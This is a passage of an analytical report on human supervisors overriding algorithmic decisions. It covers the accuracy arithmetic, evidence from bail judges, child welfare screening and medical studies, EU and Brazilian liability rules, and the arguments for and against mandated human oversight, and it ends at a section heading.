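Supervisors who correct a system's mistakes usually also change some outputs that were right. Overriding makes decisions more accurate only if the corrections outnumber these new errors. That is difficult with a good system, because it produces many right outputs for every wrong one.

### The arithmetic

Let *a* be the share of outputs that are right, *h* the share of wrong outputs that the supervisor corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs that the supervisor wrongly changes. With a supervisor, the share of right decisions is:

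*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

The first part is the right outputs the supervisor leaves alone, and the second is the wrong ones they correct. The total is greater than *a* only if:

*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

If the system is right 90% of the time, the right-hand side is 9. The supervisor must then be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one. At 99%, the figure is 99. Here is what happens to 1,000 claims at the benefits office:

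| Right outputs | *h* | *f* | Mistakes corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 40% | 5% | 40 | 45 | 895 |
| 900 | 40% | 2% | 40 | 18 | 922 |
| 990 | 40% | 2% | 4 | about 20 | about 974 |

The case handlers in the last two rows are equally good at their job, but one improves on the software's results and the other, who has the better software, makes them worse. To match the accuracy of the better software alone, the handler could wrongly override only about four correct outputs in every 1,000.

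When there are only two possible results, such as "pay" and "suspend", every override either fixes a mistake or creates one, so accuracy rises if more than half of the overrides are right. The shares of correct overrides in the table are 47%, 69% and 17%. The office can check whether overriding improves accuracy by re-examining a sample of overrides, without knowing how accurate the software is overall.

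*h* and *f* are fixed in the formula, but both may change when the software improves. The mistakes that remain are probably harder to spot, which lowers *h*. Handlers who trust the software more will also wrongly override fewer correct outputs, which lowers *f*.

#### When some mistakes are worse than others

Counting mistakes assumes that they are all equally bad. Let *C* be the harm that a correct override prevents and *D* the harm that a wrong one causes. Overriding then reduces total harm if:

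*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*) × *D*/*C*

Suppose the benefits office counts a wrongful payment as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful suspension as 10. The software recommends 1,000 suspensions, of which 990 are right, and the handler has the same skill as in the last row of the table. Without the handler, there are 10 wrongful suspensions, or 100 units of harm. With the handler, there are 6 wrongful suspensions and about 20 wrongful payments, so the number of errors rises to about 26 but the harm falls to about 80 units.

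Overriding can also make decisions more accurate but more harmful. If the software recommends 1,000 payments and 900 are right, the same handler rightly suspends 40 claims and wrongly suspends 18. The number of correct decisions rises from 900 to 922, but harm rises from 100 units to 240. Rules that let supervisors override in only one direction are based on this reasoning.

No data can show that a wrongful suspension is ten times as bad as a wrongful payment, so the office has to choose the weight. In the first example, the handler reduces harm only if that weight is at least about five.

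### Bail judges and a risk tool

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), the most thorough field study of overriding, examined 37,855 cases in which 62 American bail judges decided whether to release defendants before trial. The cases came from a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A simple points formula scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override it for any reason. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

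Whether those overrides were right is hard to tell, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants and the researchers could compare their decisions. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, which showed how often such defendants missed court or were arrested. The researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate what would have happened if everyone below that score had been released.

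They then compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate, so that a judge would not do badly just for being more lenient than the tool's designers. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with a rule that released the 80% with the lowest scores.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool, an increase of about 15%. Roughly 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, although that estimate is much less certain.

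Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the judges had released everybody. The judges apparently detained people who were, on average, safer than those they released. Releasing everybody would still have increased the number who missed court or were arrested, from about 132 to about 147 per 1,000 defendants, because more people would have been free.

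The other 10%, or about six judges, did better than the tool. This doesn't seem to have been luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half. But the estimates were too noisy to identify individual judges reliably, even with an average of about 600 cases each. An employer that wanted to give more discretion to its best supervisors would need many cases with known outcomes.

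Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with the same main results. The tool was far simpler than current AI, but the judges compared even less favorably with a more sophisticated model the researchers tried, which outperformed about 95% of them.

### What the better judges knew

To find out why some judges did better, Angelova and colleagues compared high-skill judges with the rest. They counted judges as high-skill if the chance that they beat the tool was more than 10%. This low threshold means the group may include some who did not beat it. Still, misconduct among the defendants the high-skill judges released was 1.5 percentage points lower than under the tool, while for the other judges it was 3.5 points higher.

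Both groups overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar in the data the tool used, so their override rates would not have shown which group was better. Years of experience did not predict skill either, although former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

The difference seems to lie in how judges used private information, meaning facts that they had and the tool did not use. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address or a missing phone number, neither of which predicted much. They gave too little weight to warning signs that court staff had noted, such as a threat to a victim. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money when deciding whether to set bail, while the weaker ones put more on race and other demographic factors.

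The groups also reacted differently to bad news. After a judge handled the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by about 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. A benefits handler who has just uncovered a large fraud could easily make the same mistake with the next few claimants.

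Most of this useful information was on paper. The judges usually decided from a written report, before a hearing that typically lasted less than five minutes. That is encouraging for offices where supervisors never meet the affected person, but it also means a provider could add some of the information to the tool. The supervisor's advantage would then be limited to facts too unusual to have a field in a database.

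The researchers describe this evidence as suggestive. The better judges more often required treatment for drug or alcohol problems, so some of their success may have come from the treatment rather than from better choices about whom to release.

Public pressure does not seem to make weaker judges better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive election. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their previous behavior.

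### Kentucky's judges

Overrides can also affect some groups more than others. In June 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. For defendants at low or moderate risk, the default became release without money bail, and judges who departed from it had to give a reason.

Judges often departed from the recommendations. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations, but it rose by four points, from 63% to 67%.

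*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) analysed 383,080 initial bail decisions about male defendants by 563 judges, from two years before the change to two years after it. Judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants than for white defendants at the same risk level. Differences in charges and defendants' records explained little of the growth in the gap.

Part of the explanation was geographical. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the new default more closely, so white defendants benefited more even if each judge treated Black and white defendants alike. Differences between judges explained most of the change for low-risk defendants. But for moderate-risk defendants, a gap remained when Albright compared decisions by the same judge in the same month. Megan Stevenson, a law professor who has also studied Kentucky's reform, told The Intercept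 (2020) that judges treated "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as higher risk for Black defendants.

Albright did not publish the study in a journal, and says the evidence of different treatment by the same judge is suggestive. The study did not test which overrides were right. It does show that people with the same score may be treated differently when decision-makers can depart from it.

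This doesn't mean judges were fairer before they had scores. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to unequal treatment of people with the same risk of misconduct. In the mid-Atlantic study, about a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the tool did, and these judges tended to be more accurate than the others.

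A recommendation can also change decisions without giving the supervisor new information. Kentucky's judges already had access to risk levels before 2011, so *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. For defendants near the line between moderate and high risk, a recommendation against money bail increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame if something goes wrong.

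### A fault in a child welfare tool

A more favourable result comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, using government records on the family. If the score for the risk of a child being removed from home was 18 or higher, staff needed a manager's approval to decide against investigating.

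A technical fault then caused the tool to miscalculate some scores, for instance by reading parts of a family's history as zero. The county disclosed this, and for *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been. They studied 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. The fault was a rare opportunity to see how staff respond to wrong scores, because it would be unethical to show them such scores about real children on purpose.

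The staff often noticed that something was wrong. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. They seem to have been right, since social workers went on to offer services in more than half of the cases that had been scored too low, compared with 15% of the others.

They were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that the tool marked as needing a manager's approval to drop. When the tool had marked a report by mistake, they were somewhat less likely to investigate it, but still did so 57% of the time.

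The hotline staff had several advantages over the bail judges. They heard the call and could open the records the tool used to calculate its score, where they could find any family history the tool had missed. Most had also learned to make these decisions without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether new staff would do as well.

People seem much better at checking a system's inputs for mistakes than at making forecasts that compete with its own, such as a judge's prediction that a defendant will return to court despite a bad score. A benefits handler who sees that the software has misread a medical certificate therefore has a stronger reason to override it than one who simply finds the claimant honest.

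### A review of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much like a supervisor who can override it.

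On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The effect depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

One of the experiments shows how this can happen. In two different tasks, the AI was right 73% of the time:

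| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

According to the override formula, for overriding to improve accuracy in either task, a person had to be more than 2.7 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. In the hotel review task, people spoiled four more answers than they fixed in every 100. In the bird task, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes, and more if they spoiled any right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

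Explanations and confidence ratings made no significant difference on average. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their results were better than average, but three experiments are too few to draw a conclusion.

The experiments varied widely, and many took place in laboratories with students or online workers, so the average cannot be used to predict how a particular hospital or benefits office will do.

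A better system makes overriding less valuable, but it doesn't necessarily make the final decisions worse. In the table of benefit claims, when the software improved from 90% to 99%, the handler's overrides went from adding right decisions to removing them, but the final number of right decisions still rose from 922 to about 974. Wilson and colleagues' inference from the review that better models may lead to poorer outcomes therefore does not follow.

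### Stronger systems in medicine

The experiments in the review ended before language models became common in professional work. In an American trial published in October 2024, 50 doctors worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 typically scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those using ordinary reference material scored 74%, a difference that could have been due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 92%.

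The doctors did not have to follow the model's answers, but on average they would have scored better by copying them. The trial did not test how the doctors would have done with practice, however, and some may have asked the model poor questions rather than rejected good answers. Written cases also contain all the relevant facts, so the doctors had no private information they could use to improve on the model's answers.

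Results from real clinics are more encouraging for combining human and AI judgment. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported on 39,849 patient visits. A language model checked some clinicians' work and warned them of possible mistakes, but the clinicians kept the final decision. They made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without the model. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result. The study shows that the model helped clinicians, but it can't show whether their power to reject its advice helped patients, because it had no group in which the AI decided alone.

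Both studies used models much weaker than today's. If doctors' ability to spot mistakes has not improved as fast as the models, overriding is now less likely to raise accuracy in cases where the model has all the facts. Overriding can still help when the patient has said something that nobody entered into the model.

### Whether accuracy is the right measure

All of these calculations need a standard for what counts as right, and that standard can be biased. Two neighbourhoods might each have 1,000 people on bail, of whom 100 commit a crime. Police might catch 60 offenders in one neighbourhood and 30 in the other because they patrol the first more heavily. In the data, people from the first neighbourhood would look twice as risky. A judge who treats the two groups equally would appear less accurate than a tool that detains more people from the first, although the actual crime rates are the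 same.

A common objection to American risk tools is that they often predict arrests, which depend on what the police do. Sandra Mayson, a law professor, told The Intercept that "Arrest is something the state does to you." Benefit fraud scores can have the same fault. If officials used to investigate immigrants more often than other people, the records will contain more proven fraud by immigrants, and a handler who gives the score less weight may be correcting that bias.

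The objection only partly weakens the bail study, because Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, which depend less on where police patrol. Missed dates are also an imperfect measure, since someone may be in hospital or have received the wrong date. But the conclusion would change only if the weaker judges had been right about many such cases.

Another objection is that many decisions involve more than a prediction. Green argues in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* that risk tools do not make decisions objective, because they create many new points at which people exercise discretion. For example, a tool may correctly estimate that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court, but someone must still decide whether 20% is high enough to justify jail. A judge who accepts the estimate and still releases the defendant is disagreeing with the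 policy that set the cut-off rather than making a factual mistake.

How much this matters depends on what the law allows the decision-maker to consider. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city could legally consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is fair to judge their decisions by that risk. Sentencing judges may also consider punishment and other aims, and Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply to sentencing. In Allegheny County, hotline staff declined to investigate 29% of the reports that would have scored 18 or more without the fault. Those decisions all count as mistakes when measured against the score, but the county did not expect staff to follow it every time, because they also had to consider what the caller said, whether someone had recently investigated the family, and how many investigators were available.

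People might use "values" as an excuse for any override. A benefits office could reduce this risk by asking handlers whether they disagree with the facts, the prediction or the consequence. If a handler writes that the software misread a bank statement, a colleague can check the statement. If the handler thinks the claimant is honest despite a high score, the office can investigate a sample of such claims and count how many were fraudulent.

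When a handler accepts the software's finding but rejects its consequence, the override needs a different check. For example, the software may correctly detect that a claimant failed to declare a small gift from a sister, and the handler may pay the sickness benefit anyway because suspending it would be too harsh. No later event will prove the handler right or wrong, but the office can check whether its handlers treat similar claims alike.

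## Who is liable after an override, or for not overriding

A supervisor can cause harm by overriding a right output or by leaving a wrong one alone. Who has to answer for the mistake depends on the kind of harm as well as on who made it. The table assumes a high-risk system in the EU, duties that already apply, and a supervisor who is an employee:

| What the supervisor did | Supervisor | Deployer | Provider |
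|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a right output | Not liable | AI Act fine if it breached Article 26 | AI Act fine if the design breached Article 14 |
| Followed a wrong output | National negligence law, if a careful person would have noticed | Negligence or public liability law; AI Act fine as above | Product liability law, for injury and some other damage; AI Act fine as above |
| Overrode a wrong output | Not liable if the new result is right | AI Act fine as above | AI Act fine as above |
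| Overrode a right output | National negligence law, if a careful person would not have done so | Negligence or public liability law; AI Act fine as above | Usually not liable for the harm, unless the design misled the supervisor |

Employees seldom pay compensation themselves. In Germany, for example, the state is generally liable in place of an official who makes a mistake, and can recover the money from the official only if they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Private employers are also usually liable for their employees' negligence at work. However, prosecutors can bring criminal charges against a doctor or driver whose carelessness kills someone.

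### Fines under the AI Act

The AI Act punishes breaches of duty, whether or not a particular override was right. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the amended Article 99, under which a deployer that breaches Article 26 faces the same maximum fine as a provider that breaches Article 14. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is 3% of turnover, or €60 million. For smaller companies, it is the lower of 3% of turnover and €15 million, so a recruitment agency with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000.

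These fines apply to "operators", a term that includes providers and deployers but not their employees. But a self-employed doctor who uses a diagnostic tool in their own practice is both supervisor and deployer, so could be fined.

When setting a fine, authorities must consider the harm, the number of people affected, whether the breach was intentional or negligent, and what the organisation had done to prevent it. An employer that regularly tested whether supervisors caught mistakes could present those tests as evidence of prevention.

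The fines do not compensate anyone. Each member state decides how far authorities may fine public bodies, so the benefits office might face no fine. Authorities cannot impose fines for breaching Article 14 or 26 until those duties apply.

The provider and the deployer may also answer to different authorities. According to a recital in the EU's July 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office will generally supervise systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities will still supervise deployers outside that group. If a recruitment agency's staff kept accepting bad rankings from such a system, the AI Office could investigate the system's design while a national authority investigated the agency's staffing.

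### Compensation for defective software

People injured by a faulty system will soon have a stronger claim against its provider. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, expressly counts software as a product. EU member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older products.

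Under the new rules, a manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect even if it was not negligent. The manufacturer is usually what the AI Act calls the provider. A deployer can also count as a manufacturer if it develops a system for its own use, or if it substantially modifies someone else's system outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it into service.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its design, its instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use. It is foreseeable that busy supervisors will accept some wrong outputs. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to take automation bias into account, so a provider can hardly argue that its system is safe as long as the supervisor stays alert.

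The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Once Article 14 applies, a missing override control could well trigger this presumption. If the product was defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

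For very complex products, a claimant who faces excessive difficulty proving a defect, or its link to the damage, need only show that the defect or link is likely. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

The disclosure duty falls on the parties to the case. If a patient sues only the software company, but the hospital holds the logs showing what the doctor saw and when, the patient would need to use national procedural law to obtain them.

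A larger limitation is that the directive compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. A patient who received a dangerous dose could claim, but a person who wrongly lost sickness benefit or a job could not claim for the lost money alone. Many Annex III uses, such as hiring, credit and public benefits, mostly cause purely financial losses.

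### Whether the override function is a defence

Under Article 13(1) of the directive, a manufacturer's liability to an injured person stays the same if a defect and a third party's act or omission both caused the damage. For example, if a hospital's AI system recommends a dangerous dose, a doctor confirms it and the patient is injured, this rule largely prevents the provider from arguing in its defence that the doctor could have overridden the recommendation.

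If the patient's losses are €100,000 and a court thinks the doctor was 60% to blame, the provider still owes the patient €100,000. The provider may try to recover some of this from the hospital under national law, and the two may have agreed by contract how to share such costs, but no contract can limit what the provider owes the patient. This rule is sensible because the patient did not choose the software or the doctor's workload.

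The override function can still help the provider. Courts may consider clear warnings and good controls when deciding whether the system was defective. If the injured person was also supervising the system, such as a patient who ignored an insulin pump's alarm, a court may reduce or reject the claim because of that person's own fault.

The provider also has a strong defence if the system recommended a safe dose and the doctor replaced it with a dangerous one, because the system's output did not cause the injury. The patient would have to show that something else was defective, perhaps a screen that displayed the wrong units. The provider might reply that the law required it to allow overrides, since the directive excuses defects that result from complying with legal requirements. That argument would rarely succeed, because Article 14 requires a power to override but does not stop the provider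 from adding a warning when someone enters a lethal dose.

### The law that the Commission withdrew

For losses outside the directive, claimants depend mainly on national law, which often requires them to prove negligence and causation. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make this easier. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, a link between a provider's or deployer's fault and the system's output. One such fault was a design that did not allow effective human oversight. The Commission removed the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025 and, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, has proposed no successor.

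The withdrawal has a limited effect on liability for supervisors' decisions. A recital to the proposal excluded harm caused by a person who acted after considering an AI system's advice, on the grounds that a claimant could trace the harm to that person. A claimant whose case handler confirmed a wrongful suspension would therefore probably have gained nothing from the proposed law.

That claimant can still claim under national rules on the liability of public bodies. If the handler's confirmation was so perfunctory that the decision counted as solely automated, and no exception applied, the claimant could also seek compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR, which covers financial loss and distress.

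### Brazil's strict liability rule

Brazil's bill, as Pacheco introduced it in 2023, was broader. Article 27 would have made providers and deployers of high-risk systems strictly liable for the damage they caused, including financial and moral damage, so a lost benefit would have counted. For other systems, the law would have presumed fault unless the defendant disproved it.

Each party was liable only to the extent of its part in the damage ("na medida de sua participação no dano"). This could have made the override function more useful to a provider than it is in the EU. If a court attributed 60% of a loss of 100,000 reais to the deployer's failure to correct an output, the provider might have owed only 40,000. However, Article 29 kept consumer law in place, and consumer law often makes everyone in a supply chain liable for the whole amount.

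Providers and deployers could escape liability by proving that the damage was due exclusively to the victim, a third party or an outside event. A provider could have used this defence if the deployer's supervisor had overridden a correct output without being misled by the system. The defence would have failed if a wrong output had contributed to the damage. The deployer could hardly have argued that its own supervisor was a third party.

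The Senate dropped this strict liability rule from the text it passed in December 2024. Under that text, the consumer code governs consumer cases, and the Civil Code and special laws govern the rest. Courts must consider the system's autonomy and risk when choosing the liability regime. They must also reverse the burden of proof in some cases, such as when the system's workings make proof excessively difficult for the victim. The change would matter little for a Brazilian benefits office, because the constitution already makes public bodies strictly liable for damage their officials cause.

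### How mock jurors judge doctors

Courts have rarely had to decide whether a professional should have followed an AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a report that the body handling negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Most evidence on how people would judge such cases comes from experiments with hypothetical ones.

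Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 for *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Each participant read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose or one five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

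Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints. Higher ratings suggest a lower risk of liability:

| Dose the doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors | German adults |
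|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| High, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| High, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

In 2020, following the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. In the later American sample, it raised the rating by 0.42 points. German adults gave doctors little credit for following the AI, especially when it had advised the high dose. The German doctors gave more credit for following high-dose advice, but there were only 248 of them.

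When the AI recommended the standard dose, American participants and German doctors clearly favoured accepting it. When it recommended the high dose, the doctor had to go against either the AI or normal practice, and the later study found no meaningful difference between the two choices in any group. Nearly all average ratings were above the midpoint of 4, so people did not generally see a wrong override as unreasonable.

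#### Missed brain bleeds

Bernstein and colleagues found a larger penalty in radiology. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes their experiment, in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. The researchers randomly varied whether there was an AI system, whether it detected the problem, and whether participants learned its error rate.

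Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was used, 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% did when the AI had found it but the radiologist had not. Jurors may see the AI's correct answer as proof that the mistake was avoidable, even though they would know less about its false alarms.

Telling participants how often the AI was wrong when it reported no bleed made them more lenient. Only a third then sided with the patient in the version where both had missed the bleed.

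According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people judged a radiologist who had wrongly dismissed an AI warning of a brain bleed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, with the warning already visible. The figure was 53% when the radiologist read the scan before seeing the warning and again afterwards, although the diagnosis was equally wrong.

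Participants in these experiments did not hear opposing experts or deliberate with other jurors, and most malpractice cases settle before trial. The results are therefore better evidence of which of a doctor's choices look bad to jurors than of how often a doctor would lose in court.

### What a supervisor might conclude

The brain-bleed results can serve as rough odds for a supervisor who cares only about legal risk. Suppose jurors would blame the supervisor 75% of the time after a harmful override and 50% of the time after harmful agreement, and that the harm is equally bad. Let *q* be the chance that the output is wrong. Overriding is then legally safer only if:

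0.75(1 − *q*) < 0.5*q*

This is true when *q* is above 60%. A supervisor who is 55% sure the output is wrong is safer accepting it, although an override would be better for the affected person. At 90%, overriding is much safer, because avoiding the harm matters more than how a mistake would look. Tobia and colleagues make the same point about doctors who are confident that the AI's advice will hurt a patient.

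Accepting a false alarm from an AI usually causes worry and an unnecessary scan, but rejecting a true one may leave a patient with brain damage. Fear of liability therefore encourages radiologists to accept warnings and order more tests. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State.

Liability has the opposite effect in the benefits office. A claimant whose payments stop by mistake may sue, but a fraudster paid by mistake will not, so the law gives the office a reason to welcome overrides in claimants' favour. A handler, however, may worry more about a manager finding the fraud than about a lawsuit.

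Supervisors can protect themselves from liability without following every output. The follow-up study suggests forming a view before seeing the advice, which may also help them resist wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected the advice, and give a better reason than "the system produced it". Deployers could keep the system's error rates on file, so that a court can see why a careful supervisor might have doubted the system.

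### The moral crumple zone

Many supervisors expect to be blamed whatever the law says. One doctor interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said that "it's still the psychiatrist's fault" if a suicide occurs after the psychiatrist trusted a machine.

Elish (2019) named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a person working with an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, protecting the technology's reputation.

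In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if needed. The software failed to recognise the woman, and Uber disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Within days, after video showed the driver looking down, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

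Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators had blamed the driver's inattention, but also Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and its failure to guard against their complacency. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, and the two can fall on different people. Uber quickly paid the victim's family a settlement, while the driver got a criminal record. Benefits handlers could be in a similar position if their office compensates a claimant and then disciplines the handler who clicked "confirm", especially as the AI Act does not expressly protect them.

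One argument for liability is that people with real authority should answer for how they use it. The driver in Tempe was there to watch the road and was able to brake, but investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. Police concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped in time. If supervisors never had to answer for such failures, they would have less reason to pay attention, and the people affected would be subject to a power that nobody had to use carefully. American aviation rules take this approach, making the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the "final authority" on its operation.

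This reply is right about supervisors who really have control, but a job title or an override button does not prove control. In another of Elish's cases, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to operators that it had delivered no dose. The operators could not have known, and they escaped the blame. The lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. A benefits handler who sees only a fraud score and has two minutes to decide is closer to those operators, but one who has plenty of time and ignores a doctor's letter is closer to the driver.

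German employment law offers a reasonable way to divide liability between employees and employers. Employees generally owe their employer nothing for damage caused by slight negligence, share the cost for ordinary negligence, and may have to pay all of it for gross negligence. Courts also consider how risky the work was and whether the employer could have insured against the damage. An employer that gave a handler 200 files a day would struggle to argue that missing an error was gross negligence.

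Others can share the blame with a careless supervisor. The Tempe driver should have watched the road, and Uber should have expected that a person sitting alone for hours in a self-driving car would stop watching.

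## Arguments for and against relying on human override

The case for laws such as Article 14 of the AI Act has four premises:

1. Designers cannot foresee every error a system will make.
2. A person on the spot can recognise the errors they missed.
3. That person is able and willing to act.
4. The result is better, or more legitimate, than other safeguards would give.

If the second or third premise fails, supervisors catch few mistakes, even if the first is true. The fourth can fail even if the others hold, because testing might do the same job at lower cost. It can also hold for reasons that have little to do with mistakes, such as respect for the people affected.

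### Errors that designers miss

Hardly anyone disputes that a person may know relevant facts that a system does not take into account. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that the patient can be given blood. That assumption is usually right, but it is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows this can adjust the estimate. Similarly, benefits software might treat a sudden rise in late medical certificates as fraud when a flood has closed the local surgeries.

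Simple testing could have revealed some of the worst failures beforehand. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check and, if they didn't reply, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. At that rate, a trial on 50 old cases would have produced about 46 mistakes.

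*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that policymakers who don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it, or stop using it if they can't. That is the right response to a program like MIDAS. But a test covers only the situations somebody thought to include, so unusual errors will remain. This supports human override as a backstop for a system that has passed its tests, but does not justify launching one with known faults.

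### Recognising the errors

Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, lost federal housing assistance because of a mistaken automated background check. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into the result. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells the story as a powerful example of what people fear from machines, but argues against a general right to a human decision.

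Green thinks that supervisors like this are the exception and that most research shows people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. Part of the difficulty is that an organisation buys a system because it does a job better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Green adds that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

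When a person reviewed the fraud findings made by Michigan's program, 44% were still wrong. The error rate without a reviewer was more than twice as high, although the two groups of cases may have differed, so review may not explain the whole gap. The state settled a class action by promising to involve a person in every finding of fraud. That was an improvement, but human review is not enough when nearly half of the reviewed findings are wrong.

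The objection is much weaker when the supervisor knows something the system doesn't. Whoever helped Taylor only had to check whether the program had the right facts, not predict anything. The child welfare staff in Allegheny County, who caught many of the scores that a technical fault had made too low, had a similar advantage. The second premise is therefore plausible when the inputs are wrong or the circumstances are unusual, but doubtful when the supervisor has only the system's data and a hunch. Green accepts that better methods, such as asking people to decide before they see the system's advice, could improve oversight, and says that how much they would improve it is an open empirical question.

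### Being able and willing to act

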